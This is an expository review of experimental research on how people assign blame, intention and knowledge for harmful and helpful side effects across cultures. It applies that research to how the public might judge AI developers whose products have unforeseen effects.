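Blame for an unforeseen harm depends on whether people accept ignorance or accident as an excuse, and some societies accept these excuses much less readily than others. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

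Participants judged stories about hitting someone, poisoning a village well, stealing and breaking a food taboo. The person acted on purpose in some versions and by accident in others, for example by tripping and striking someone or by taking another person's bag, thinking it was their own. Other versions left the intention unstated and gave the person a motive for or against the act. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

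Across all the societies, people judged intentional wrongs more harshly, but the difference was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It was not statistically significant among the Himba of Namibia or the people of Yasawa in Fiji. Barrett and colleagues also described a man who strikes someone to break up what he thinks is a fight, when the two people are only playing. His mistake greatly reduced condemnation in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but not in Yasawa.

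People in Yasawa still took some reasons into account. Like people in virtually every society that judged these stories, they excused someone who struck another person in self-defence or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Cognition and Culture's *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments* reports that Yasawans also tended to rate intentional wrongs as worse and more deserving of punishment. But they expected wrongs that were less intentional to do more damage to a person's reputation, so combining the three ratings hid the difference.

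The accidents in these stories were unforeseen, but the stories don't distinguish accidents that care would have prevented from unavoidable ones. The stories also involve direct acts, such as a blow or a theft, so they are only a loose guide to how people would judge a company whose product has an unexpected side effect.

### Kinship and the weight of intention

In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues propose that intention matters less where extended families organise most of social life. People there deal mainly with relatives and others they have known for years. They can predict someone's behaviour from family ties and shared rules, so they gain less by working out what the person was thinking. In a city of strangers, intentions are a more useful guide to whom to trust.

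Arguing about intentions can also be dangerous. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, the clans may agree that he did it but never agree on whether he meant to. A rule that requires payment for any killing, deliberate or not, leaves them less to fight over. Curtin and colleagues looked for such strict liability rules in ethnographic records. Of the 38 societies with enough information, 16 clearly had them, 10 had partial or less clear versions, and 12 did not have them. In one Albanian case, a revolver went off while two men were examining it and killed one of them. The community held the survivor guilty of murder but let him settle with a payment because of the circumstances.

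To test the theory, the researchers scored the ten societies from Barrett's study on practices such as cousin marriage, extended households and clan ownership of land. Where kinship was more intensive, people judged accidental wrongs more harshly, by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation on the kinship scale. Judgments of intentional wrongs hardly varied with kinship intensity.

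Ten societies is a very small sample for a theory of this kind, and Los Angeles differs from a Fijian village in many ways besides kinship. Curtin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and their results are correlational. In the ethnographic records, strict liability was somewhat more common where kinship was more intensive, but the estimate was too imprecise to confirm a link.

Customs about discussing other people's thoughts may also matter. Some Pacific societies hold that nobody can truly know another person's mind and discourage speculation about it. In *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues found that Fijians with such customs gave more weight to outcomes than to intentions. They gave intentions more weight when the researchers prompted them to think about thoughts, which suggests that they could use information about intentions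 but did not normally focus on it.

Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, give a reason not to infer people's private judgments from their rules. In Madagascar, people expect incest to bring catastrophe even when the couple didn't know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet the same people understand that the couple didn't mean to do wrong, so demanding that someone repair a harm does not necessarily mean blaming them for it.

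### Developers with users in many countries

None of these cross-cultural studies tested blame or credit for AI developers. A four-country study of AI-generated content compared credit with blame for people who use AI, not for the companies that build it. Applying these findings to developers therefore means extrapolating from judgments about chairmen, chiefs and people who trip.

The evidence suggests that credit for foreseen side effects may vary more between countries than blame does. Indians and Americans gave similar answers about a chairman whose decision had a harmful side effect, but very different answers when the side effect was helpful. If the same holds for AI, a company that knowingly releases a harmful product would face similar blame in India and the United States, while one whose product has a helpful side effect might get more credit in India.

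AI developers may not get the favourable treatment that Samoan villagers gave their chief, because it depended on the leader's status within the community and a foreign company may look more like an outsider. Kupfer and colleagues describe research in which strongly partisan Americans gave less weight to excuses from members of the other party than to excuses from members of their own. Users might respond the same way to a foreign developer's excuses, though a foreign company is not closely comparable to a rival party.

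Large differences in how much weight people give to intention also appear outside small villages. Curtin and colleagues cite research in which Japanese participants gave less weight than Americans to a wrongdoer's state of mind when judging responsibility and punishment, even though Japan borrowed many of its legal institutions from the West. If that difference extends to companies, convincing evidence that a developer had not foreseen a harm would help it less in Japan than in the United States.

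## Why harmful side effects seem more intentional than helpful ones

Knobe's chairman has the same knowledge and gives the same reply in the help and harm stories, but most people call only the harm intentional. Researchers disagree about the role of moral judgment. Some think it is part of what people mean by "intentionally". Others think it distorts people's view of what the chairman had in mind, or affects only the words they use to describe him.

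The disagreement is relevant to whether a developer can change people's judgment by showing concern. Suppose two companies each build a hospital scheduling model and learn from a trial run that it will make village patients wait twenty minutes longer. One manager says, "I'm worried about those patients, but we need the savings." The other says, "I don't care about those patients. I just want the savings." Both companies release their models, and the waits grow by the same amount.

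The experiments behind the main explanations concern side effects that the agent foresaw or results that the agent was aiming for. None involved an AI developer, so each explanation's implications for the two managers are predictions, supported at best by studies of other people.

### A standard that moves

Knobe's own explanation, which he developed partly with the philosopher Dean Pettit, is that people place the agent's attitude to a result on a scale from strongly against to strongly in favour, then compare it with the attitude they would expect people to have. If the agent is more in favour than this default, they call the result intentional.

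Moral evaluation sets the default attitude with which people compare the chairman's. On a scale from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly in favour), people expect anyone to be mildly against harming the environment, say at −2, and mildly in favour of helping it, say at +2. The chairman doesn't care, which puts him at 0 in both stories. Because 0 is above the default for harm but below the default for help, people judge that he harmed the environment intentionally but didn't help it intentionally. On this view, people aren't making a mistake when they answer differently, because a moral standard is built into the concept of acting intentionally.

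*What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?* (Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy, 2019) tested whether a side effect seems more intentional when most people would be reluctant about it. In the story participants read, Snoj lives on a planet where all flowers are yellow. He buys fertiliser to make his tree grow as high as possible. The salesman warns him that it will also make blue flowers grow, but Snoj says he doesn't care. One group read that most people on the planet would be reluctant about blue flowers, and another read that most would be excited. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 whether Snoj had grown the blue flowers intentionally, the first group averaged 4.35 and the second 3.18, although Snoj's attitude was the same in both versions. The experiment had only 80 participants, and Proft and colleagues acknowledge that the sentence about reluctance may also have made people more willing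 to blame him.

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, object that nobody has measured the early moral judgment that is supposed to set the default, and point out that the same asymmetry appears for behaviour with no moral content. Proft and colleagues accept the second point and broaden the theory so that the default is whatever people normally think of a result, moral or not. But the broader theory doesn't specify in advance when the default will shift, so researchers have to measure people's expectations before they can predict anything.

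If people expect a manager's attitude toward making patients wait to be −2, the indifferent manager, at 0, is above that default, and they should say that he lengthened the waits intentionally. They should say the same of the worried manager unless his worry is at least as strong as they would expect of anyone, so he would avoid this judgment at −3 but not at −1. But they also know that he released the model, which may make them doubt that he was ever at −3.

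### A wish to blame

According to the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, people want to blame someone for a harmful act before they have worked out what he intended. The act provokes an immediate negative reaction to him, and they adjust their view of the facts to support the blame. They may see him as more of a cause of the harm, better able to foresee it, or acting more intentionally. A helpful act provokes no such reaction, so people have no blame to justify and take the chairman's indifference at face value.

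Alicke's best-known study, from 1992, used a story about a driver who has an accident while speeding home to hide either a present for his parents or cocaine. Participants blamed the driver more for the accident, and judged him more of a cause of it, when he wanted to hide cocaine, although what he wanted to hide has no obvious bearing on how the accident happened.

Malle and colleagues think a driver's motive may have some bearing on his part in an accident. A man rushing home to hide cocaine may well drive more recklessly than one rushing to hide a present. If so, giving him a larger part in the accident is a sensible guess and not a bias. Alicke didn't ask participants how careful they thought each driver was, so his experiment can't separate the two possibilities. In an older study by the psychologist Frank Fincham, people inferred a stronger desire to do damage when the damage was worse.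 That inference predicted how much they blamed the wrongdoer, which fits the usual order of judging intention first and blame afterwards.

Malle and colleagues propose a compromise in which people react at once to a bad event but blame a person only after considering causes and intentions. Testing this would require measuring the two reactions separately as a story unfolds, which nobody had done when they wrote in 2012.

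Hindriks, Douven and Singmann (2016) found in *A New Angle on the Knobe Effect* that judgments of intention correlated with blame but not with praise. This fits Alicke's model better, since one would expect it if a wish to blame inflates judgments of intention and a wish to praise does not. But, as with Knobe's own correlation, judgments of intention could instead be influencing blame. The large German survey, however, also found a correlation with praise, about as strong as the one with blame.

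According to Alicke's model, people should rate the indifferent manager higher on intention because his remark makes them angrier. Their anger should also affect their answers to questions on which his attitude is irrelevant. They should rate his company as more of a cause of the longer waits, and perhaps as having been more certain that the waits would occur, even though both companies saw the same trial results. Nobody has tested this prediction on developers.

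### Saying "intentional" to convey blame

In Alicke's model, people sincerely believe that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed instead that people say this without believing it. In their view, readers of the harm story think the chairman deserves blame, but the researcher asks them whether he acted intentionally. Answering "no" would sound like an excuse ("he didn't do it on purpose"), so they say yes. Readers of the help story have nobody to blame, so they can answer "no" without implying anything they don't believe.

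If this is right, people should stop calling the harm intentional once they have another way to condemn the chairman. Linguists call this cancelling an implication. Several attempts to cancel the side-effect effect failed before Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported a success in 2021. They suspected that earlier studies hadn't let participants condemn the chairman strongly enough, so they wrote a statement that did. It read that he hadn't harmed the environment intentionally, but had done so knowingly, was morally responsible and should be blamed. Participants agreed with this statement about as much as readers of the help story agreed that the chairman hadn't helped the environment intentionally.

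In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler noticed that those participants could blame the chairman only by agreeing with this statement. People might have accepted the first half so that they could agree with the second. The researchers tested this in three experiments, all using the harm story.

In one study, 67 people ranked four statements about a chairman who harmed the environment. Each statement said whether he did so intentionally and whether he deserved blame. If people privately thought the harm was unintentional, most should have preferred the statement that he harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally and deserves blame. Only 21% ranked that statement first, while 52% ranked first the statement that he acted intentionally and knowingly and deserves blame.

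In the second experiment, some participants rated all four statements and others rated only one. If people call the harm intentional in order to blame the chairman, those who can also blame him in other ways should be less likely to call it intentional, but the ratings were almost the same in both groups. In the third experiment, 54 people rated a statement blaming the chairman and then a statement that he had harmed the environment intentionally. None of them agreed with the first and disagreed with the second.

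The samples are small, and the last result can't hold for everyone, since some respondents in the German survey blamed the chairman while denying that the harm was intentional. However, that survey also asked about blame before intention, so respondents had already had a chance to condemn the chairman, and the great majority still called the harm intentional. A defender of Alicke's model could reply that rating the blame first made them want to justify it. That reply doesn't help someone who thinks respondents called the harm intentional only to express blame.

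Sytsma and colleagues also found that, of the 50 people who rated all four statements, half agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and that he didn't, as long as each statement also blamed him. The researchers can't fully explain this. People may have switched between the narrow sense of "intentionally", which requires a goal, and the wide one, which requires only knowledge. The wording "didn't intentionally, but knowingly" might lead readers to the narrow sense. An older study by Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski gives this idea some support. When asked to explain their answers, people who said the harm wasn't intentional tended to mention the chairman's motive, while those who said it was tended to mention what he knew.

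Laurent, Reich and Skorinko argue from four experiments in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020) that people take a question about intentional helping literally but interpret one about intentional harming differently. If so, the two groups in a side-effect experiment are answering different questions, and their answers are harder to compare than they seem.

If people say "intentional" only to convey blame, they should say it of both managers, because both knowingly made patients wait. They should say it more often of the indifferent one only if they think he deserves more blame. They should also stop calling either manager's act intentional if they can first express as much blame as they want. The third experiment tested a similar prediction with the indifferent chairman, and participants still called his act intentional.

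### When people can choose a better word

Guglielmo and Malle (2010), in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, also doubt that people really regard the harm as intentional, but for another reason. Participants know that the chairman was aware of the harm and went ahead. If they can only answer yes or no to whether he harmed intentionally, "no" may seem to deny that he knew. In two of their six experiments, Guglielmo and Malle therefore let participants choose among several descriptions of what the agent had done, and participants rarely chose the one that called the side effect intentional. They distinguished between bringing it about "knowingly" and "intentionally", even when the act was immoral.

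The other four experiments suggest that people answer differently about help because of what the agent wants. The more strongly the agent wanted the result, the more intentional people judged it to be, for both moral and non-moral actions. People may therefore take the chairman's "I don't care" about harm as a sign that he is unusually willing to let it happen, but take the same words about a benefit to mean only that he doesn't want it. Malle and colleagues write that whether the outcome is good or bad no longer affects judgments of intention once researchers control for the agent's desire and the difficulty of the action.

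People who choose one description do not necessarily reject the others. Someone asked for the best description of a bird in the garden may choose "robin" over "bird" without doubting that a robin is a bird. Likewise, "knowingly" may be the best description of what the chairman did even if "intentionally" is also true. The ranking experiment by Sytsma and colleagues avoids this problem because both of the leading statements described the chairman as acting knowingly, but they differed on whether he also acted intentionally. Most people ranked the statement that he did above the statement that he did not.

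The two findings are still compatible if "intentionally" has two senses. When people can also choose "knowingly", they may reserve "intentionally" for cases where the agent was trying to bring about the result. If so, a survey could find that most of the public thinks a company harmed its users intentionally, or that hardly anyone does, depending on the answer choices.

People who can choose their own description should say that both managers knowingly lengthened the waits. If they have to rate intention, they should rate the worried manager lower because he wanted the result less. This difference in ratings is the best-supported prediction about the two managers, since *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* tested the effect of desire directly, though not on developers. It may hold less well for companies. In Michael and Szigeti's experiments, people rated the harm as only slightly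 less intentional when every board member had opposed the program than when the board said it didn't care.

### When the result depends on what the agent wanted

Quillien and German (2021) offer the newest of the five explanations in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*. They propose that people call a result intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen, or not to happen. That attitude must also affect the result through a decision the agent makes. If a nervous climber's wish to be rid of his partner makes his hands shake so badly that he drops the rope, his wish caused the fall, but he didn't drop the rope intentionally.

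To judge whether one thing caused another, people imagine how events might have gone differently. They more readily imagine changes that make things normal, meaning closer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. After a collision, for example, they imagine the driver who ran the red light stopping, not the other driver. The chairman's lack of concern is abnormal, so people imagine a chairman who cares about the environment as he should. In the harm story, that chairman would reject the program and the harm wouldn't happen. In the help story, he would still approve it and the environment would still benefit. The chairman's attitude therefore made a difference to the harm but not to the benefit.

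Quillien and German tested this on 198 people, who answered on a scale from 1 to 9. They first asked whether the chairman's indifference to the environment had caused the result, and then whether he had brought it about intentionally.

| | Harm story | Help story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| His not caring caused the result | 7.23 | 4.42 | 2.81 |
| He brought it about intentionally | 7.26 | 3.06 | 4.20 |

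Judgments of causation show the same asymmetry, as predicted, but it is smaller, so something else may add to the difference in judgments of intention. The order of the questions may also have encouraged people to match their second answer to their first.

A more serious objection is that people might base their judgments of causation on their judgments of intention, rather than the reverse, or that some third factor might influence both. Quillien and German answer with an experiment about a two-person committee that considers a professor's request for new computers. Mr A almost always votes yes and Mr B almost always votes no, but this time both vote yes and the professor gets the computers. The researchers told some participants that approval required both votes, and others that one vote was enough.

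If the request needs both votes, it would normally have failed, so Mr B's unusual support makes the difference. If it needs only one, Mr A would probably have carried it anyway, and what Mr B wanted hardly matters. People rated Mr B's act as more intentional than Mr A's under the two-vote rule (5.67 against 5.22 on a scale from 1 to 7), but less intentional under the one-vote rule (4.83 against 5.39). A general tendency to see unusual behaviour as more intentional can't explain this reversal. However, the differences are small, and the researchers excluded about a third of the participants for failing simple checks. The committee members also wanted the result, so it wasn't a side effect.

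The explanation is incomplete when different kinds of normality conflict. Suppose a bad marksman who wants to kill his aunt shoots at her from far away and kills her by luck. His wish is morally abnormal, so it should seem an important cause of her death. But a shot like his would usually miss, which should make the wish seem a weak cause. Most people say he killed her intentionally, but Quillien and German concede that current models don't clearly predict this. The same conflict could arise for AI developers. Readers may think managers ought to care about the patients but suspect that most don't, and the theory doesn't predict which expectation they will use.

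If readers expect real concern, they should judge the indifferent manager's act to be more intentional than the worried manager's, because a manager with a normal attitude would have held back the model. The worried manager's attitude is closer to normal, so readers have less reason to imagine him with a different one. They may still judge his act somewhat intentional, since a manager who worried a little more might also have held back the model.

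This explanation also implies that people shouldn't call an unforeseen harm intentional, however callous the manager is, because his attitude to longer waits can't influence his decision if the possibility never occurs to him. But a slight suspicion may be enough. In another experiment by Quillien and German, people read about agents who succeeded at something they had thought they had little or no chance of doing, such as a bowler who knocked over what he believed were 200-pound metal pins. Participants' ratings averaged 2.24 out of 7 for whether the agent had believed he would succeed, but 4.64 for whether he had acted intentionally. All these agents wanted the result, so the experiment doesn't establish that a faint suspicion is enough for a side effect.

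### Testing the explanations against each other

Most of these experiments test one explanation at a time, but the Göttingen researchers compared four by varying the kind of rule Snoj would break by using his fertiliser. In the moral version, the fertiliser either kills a neighbour's flowers or makes more of them grow. In the other three versions, it produces either blue or yellow flowers. One is set on a planet where a rule allows only yellow flowers in gardens, another where everyone happens to grow yellow ones, and the third where all flowers are yellow.

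Different groups of participants then rated intention and four possible sources of the asymmetry. Two were blame, as in Alicke's model, and the default attitude, as in Knobe's. The third, whether Snoj ought to buy the fertiliser, came from the philosopher Richard Holton, who argues that knowingly breaking a norm is enough to break it intentionally, whereas following one intentionally requires being guided by it. The fourth was surprise, which Proft and colleagues took from *Norms inform mental state ascriptions* (Uttich and Lombrozo, 2010). According to that theory, breaking a norm reveals more about a person's mind than following one, since people follow norms for many reasons.

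The table shows the difference between the two results' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. A positive number means the norm-breaking result seemed more intentional, surprising or blameworthy, less like something Snoj ought to accept, or less welcome to the planet's inhabitants. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| What people rated | Harm to a neighbour's flowers | Rule: only yellow flowers | Custom: everyone grows yellow | Nature: all flowers are yellow |
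|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 1.43* | 1.00* | 1.10* | −0.30 |
| Whether he ought to buy the fertiliser | 2.47* | 2.00* | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Surprise | 0.82 | 1.03* | 0.66 | 1.20* |
| Blame | 2.40* | 1.47* | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Default attitude | 2.23* | 1.40* | 1.70* | −0.40 |

Only the default attitude follows the same pattern as intention, with a clear difference in the first three columns and none in the fourth. The custom is the most informative case, because people thought Snoj had acted more intentionally when he went against the custom but blamed him hardly any more. This is hard to explain if the asymmetry comes from a wish to blame, whether that wish distorts people's beliefs or changes what they say. However, Proft and colleagues note that Alicke's model concerns spontaneous reactions, which a deliberate rating of blame may miss.

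The evidence for Knobe's explanation is weaker than the match suggests. The difference in the intention asymmetry across the four columns fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The explanation also fits the differences between ratings better than it fits their actual levels. The default attitude averaged 3.93 both for blue flowers where custom favoured yellow and for yellow flowers where all flowers were yellow. Snoj was equally indifferent in both cases, so Knobe's theory gives no reason to expect different intention ratings, but people rated his act at 4.60 in the first case and 3.45 in the second.

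The Göttingen experiments came before the causal explanation and don't test it, but that explanation would predict much the same pattern. If everyone on the planet is reluctant about blue flowers, readers can imagine a Snoj who shares the reluctance and doesn't buy the fertiliser. If blue flowers are merely unusual, readers have no reason to imagine him feeling differently. The committee experiment separates the two theories and favours the causal one. The number of votes required changes neither what Mr B wants nor the attitude people would expect of him, so a theory that only compares those two attitudes can't explain why the order reversed. The experiment also counts against the idea that people judge intention from what an act reveals, because participants thought Mr B's vote revealed more about what he wanted than Mr A's did, by a similar margin under both rules.

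Neither theory easily explains the results from India. Clark and colleagues attribute the high share of Indians who call helpful side effects intentional to a belief that helping is a duty. But in Knobe's theory, such a duty should make people expect a more favourable attitude to helping. The indifferent chairman would then fall further below the default, and fewer people should say that he helped intentionally. In the causal theory, the help wouldn't depend on the chairman's attitude, because he would still have approved the program if he had cared as he should. Indian participants may have assumed that the chairman privately wanted to do his duty, whatever he said, but that would need testing.

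Borrowing the committee's voting rules would give a better test than simply comparing the two managers, because all five explanations are consistent with people judging the indifferent manager more harshly. In this test, two executives approve a model that they know will make patients wait longer. The first almost always approves such models, and the second almost always refuses. If the causal theory extends to harmful side effects, people should judge the second executive's approval as more intentional than the first's when the release requires both signatures, and as less intentional when either signature is enough. Under Knobe's theory, the signature rule should make no difference.

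## How people decide what a developer knew or should have known

When an AI system has an unexpected side effect, the public has to work out what the developer knew. If the developer says it didn't know, people may doubt the claim, or they may accept it but think the developer should have found out.

### The path model of blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe how people get from noticing that something is wrong to blaming someone for it. They call their theory the path model because people's answer to one question determines which question they consider next. In the hospital case, where a scheduling model makes village patients wait longer, the questions would be:

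1. Did something happen that violates a norm? Some patients waited twenty minutes longer than they should have.
2. Did a person or group cause it? If snow had delayed the doctors, patients might be annoyed but would have nobody to blame. Here the company's model caused the delay.
3. Did the company cause it intentionally?
4. If so, what were its reasons? People blame the company less if they think the reasons justify the longer waits.
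5. If not, should the company have prevented the longer waits, and could it have foreseen and stopped them?

The answer to the third question determines which defence can help the company. If people think the company lengthened the waits intentionally, it needs a good reason, such as using the savings to keep an emergency ward open. "We didn't know" is a defence only if people think the harm was unintentional, and the company must still persuade them that it couldn't have known, which it can't do if it skipped a routine check.

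Malle and colleagues expect people to consider the duty to prevent harm before the ability to prevent it, because duty usually takes less information to judge. Someone who hears that a driver has killed a pedestrian knows at once that drivers must avoid this, but needs more details to decide whether this driver could have avoided it. Likewise, people can easily assume that a company selling to hospitals should protect patients, but they need to know about its data and tests to judge whether it could have foreseen the longer waits. Malle acknowledges that people have considerable leeway in deciding what someone could have known, so bias can easily affect this judgment.

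Many experiments support the idea that people blame an agent more for harm the agent foresaw or could have foreseen, and even four-year-olds take this into account. Researchers have less direct evidence about the effect of duty on blame, because most use stories in which the agent obviously had a duty. In a 1997 experiment that Malle and colleagues cite, participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to the precaution of putting on seat belts. By analogy, people may blame a developer more if a critic can name the test that would have revealed the problem.

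In *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (Mandel, 2010), ratings of causal impact predicted blame but ratings of control and foreseeability did not, which fits the model poorly. Mandel studied a single case, and if participants largely agreed that the harm was foreseeable, their foreseeability ratings may have varied too little to predict blame. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people always weigh foreseeability carefully.

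### Why unintended help has no matching route to praise

Suppose the company makes the same careless release, but the village patients' waits get shorter. People blame a careless company for longer waits because it could and should have prevented them but didn't. The same questions about duty and ability don't make sense for shorter waits. The company has no duty to prevent them, so it neither fails in a duty nor goes beyond one by allowing them.

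Malle argues that people blame others for accidents partly to encourage them to take more care. Praising a developer for a lucky accident would serve no similar purpose, since the developer did nothing it could deliberately repeat. Praise also seems to depend less on what was in a person's mind. Guglielmo and Malle asked 92 adults to judge people who had thought about, wanted, planned or carried out various good and bad acts. On a scale from 0 to 7, average blame rose from 3.13 for thinking about a bad act to 4.40 for planning one, while average praise for good acts rose only from 3.47 to 3.87. These were acts people had in mind, not side effects, but the result suggests that internal emails revealing a developer's thinking could change blame more than praise.

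Accidental help can still earn praise. Kupfer and colleagues describe research in which people gave much less blame for a harmful result when the agent couldn't control it, but did not reduce praise in the same way for a helpful result the agent couldn't control. *Which Matters More* (Li, Xiao and Sun, 2025) reports a similar difference in Chinese online experiments, where about 620 people judged stories about harm and a similar number judged stories about help. Ratings of the agent's intention predicted blame much better than ratings of the outcome did (standardised weights of 0.70 and 0.26). For praise, outcome ratings were the slightly better predictor (0.51, against 0.44 for intention).

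However, the helpful stories differ from the hospital case. In one, somebody warns a skier about rubbish on the slope, despite thinking the skier is skilled enough to avoid it, and the warning saves him from a fall. The warning was friendly even if it seemed unnecessary. A company that shortens patients' waits while trying to save money has done nothing comparable for them. The weights also measure how strongly praise varied with intention and outcome, not how much praise people gave for accidental help.

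### Knowledge of harm and knowledge of help

People may also differ over what an agent knew. In 2010 the philosophers James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter gave Knobe's chairman stories to 749 students and asked whether the chairman knew that the program would harm, or help, the environment. In both stories the vice-president tells him what will happen, but the students were more willing to say that he knew about the harm than about the benefit. This finding is called the epistemic side-effect effect ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge).

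*Epistemic Side-Effect Effect* (Maćkiewicz, Kuś and colleagues, 2022) combined 98 comparisons of this kind, with 12,568 respondents in total. The average effect size was d = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.72), slightly below the 0.74 in the original experiment. An effect of 0.64 means that a randomly chosen reader of a harm story would rate the agent's knowledge higher than a randomly chosen reader of a help story about two times out of three. For judgments of intention in Many Labs 2, the figure was about nine out of ten. Some small studies reported unusually large effects, and when the researchers corrected for the possibility that studies with weaker results were missing, the average fell to 0.52.

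The size of the effect varied widely. It averaged 0.85 in the 16 comparisons that used Knobe's environment stories or translations of them. Even among these, the true effect seems to range from about 0.2 to 1.5, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

The effect was smaller when the story involved a norm that wasn't moral, such as a legal or aesthetic rule. It was also smaller when people were asked what an onlooker knew instead of the person who acted, which reduced the average to 0.31. Because the effect shrank but didn't disappear for onlookers, who hadn't caused the harm, a wish to blame may explain part of it but probably not all. The effect was about the same size when the story gave the side effect a low probability, which counts against the idea that people attribute more knowledge of the harm to the chairman because they think it more likely.

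These experiments mainly cover foreseen side effects, so they don't establish that people will say a developer knew about a side effect when it had received no warning. They are more relevant when the warning was ambiguous. For example, suppose a trial run slightly changed village patients' waits and an engineer mentioned it in an email. People would probably be more willing to say that the company knew if the waits later grew than if they shrank.

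### What the agent expected and what happened

Oda (2023) separated what an agent expected from what happened, using Knobe's story about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill. In the help version, nobody dies. In the three harm versions, the lieutenant expects some of the ten soldiers to be killed, but the number who die varies. Oda analysed answers from 258 Japanese adults who each read one version and passed a check that they understood it.

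| What the lieutenant expected | Soldiers killed | Median rating of intention (0–8) | Median blame (0–8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers escape the line of fire | 0 | 5 | – |
| Some soldiers die | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Some soldiers die | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Some soldiers die | 10 | 8 | 7 |

People rated the lieutenant's act as more intentional when he expected deaths than when he expected a rescue, even if nobody died in either story. The number of deaths made no reliable difference to these ratings. The share of readers giving the highest possible rating was 48% when nobody died and 59% when five or ten soldiers did, but with only about 60 readers per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People blamed the lieutenant less when all the soldiers survived, but they blamed him no more for ten deaths than for five.

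In all four versions, the agent knows the likely result. A story in which the lieutenant expects everyone to be safe but soldiers die would be more informative about unforeseen harm. If judgments of intention follow expectations, few people should call those deaths intentional. Likewise, few should say that an AI developer intentionally caused a harm they believe it was unaware of. People could still blame the developer heavily, because blame also depends on the outcome and on what the developer should have known.

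### Judging after the event

Something has usually gone wrong before people ask what a developer should have known. By then they are prone to two biases. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an event has happened, to overestimate how predictable it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments on both, with 2,043 participants. In the first, 169 people in the United States read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. She took precautions against flooding in previous years, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses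 and kills a worker and his two children. The flood is an unforeseen harm that she arguably could have foreseen.

People who read the second ending thought a flood had been more likely and that Ms Russel had weaker grounds for expecting no flood. They also judged her more negligent and more deserving of blame and punishment. The flood seems to have increased blame indirectly, by making people think she should have foreseen it. Once the researchers accounted for judgments of probability and negligence, the outcome had no reliable further effect on blame. These judgments explained only about a third of the outcome's effect on punishment.

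*Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) reports a similar result, using a story about a man who confronts a suspected intruder. In some versions the man kills the suspect, who turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. Bad outcomes affected blame mainly by making the man seem more negligent. People usually assigned severe punishment only when they thought he was negligent and the outcome was bad. People may therefore demand severe punishment for a careless AI developer whose product does damage, but not for an equally careless one whose product happens to do none.

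The people a system harms may pay even more attention to the outcome. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, 592 participants judged harmful acts either as outsiders or as if they were the victim. Intention predicted outsiders' blame better than the outcome did (0.62 against 0.35), but the outcome was the better predictor when people imagined being the victim (0.52 against 0.40). Outsiders were also asked how much the agent "should" be blamed, while those imagining themselves as the victim were asked whether they would blame the agent, which may explain some of the difference. If the result holds for AI, users may be less easily persuaded than the general public by a developer's claim that it didn't know.

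Kneer and Skoczeń compared a harmful outcome with a neutral one, so their experiments don't measure whether people also overrate how foreseeable a benefit was. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) compares success with failure in a 692-person replication of a classic experiment on outcome bias. But success there means achieving what the decision-maker wanted, not producing a helpful side effect.

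*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* covers both good and bad events. People remembered their earlier expectations as closer to what happened than they really were, which is a form of hindsight bias, but they rated the outcomes as less foreseeable afterwards. Knowing how something turned out doesn't always make it seem obvious, so people may not find every AI accident foreseeable in retrospect.

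### When a bad outcome is good evidence

It can be reasonable to think worse of a developer after something goes wrong, because careless developers cause more accidents. Suppose 100 developers each receive a warning about a possible harm and 20 of them ignore it. Harm follows in 10 of those 20 cases and in 8 of the other 80. Developers who ignored the warning are then 20% of the whole group but 10 of the 18 cases where harm occurred, or about 56%.

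| | Developers | Cases of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the warning | 20 | 10 |
| Acted on the warning | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 18 |

Before learning what happened, an observer should think there is a 20% chance that a particular developer ignored the warning. After learning that its product caused harm, the observer should raise this to 10 out of 18, or about 56%. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

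P(ignored | harm) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.56

An observer is therefore not biased if they raise their estimate from 20% to 56% that the developer failed to act on the warning. Raising it to 90% would be an overreaction, and leaving it at 20% would ignore the evidence. Even at 56%, the correct figure, there is a 44% chance that the developer did act on the warning, so it would be a mistake to treat the developer as certainly guilty.

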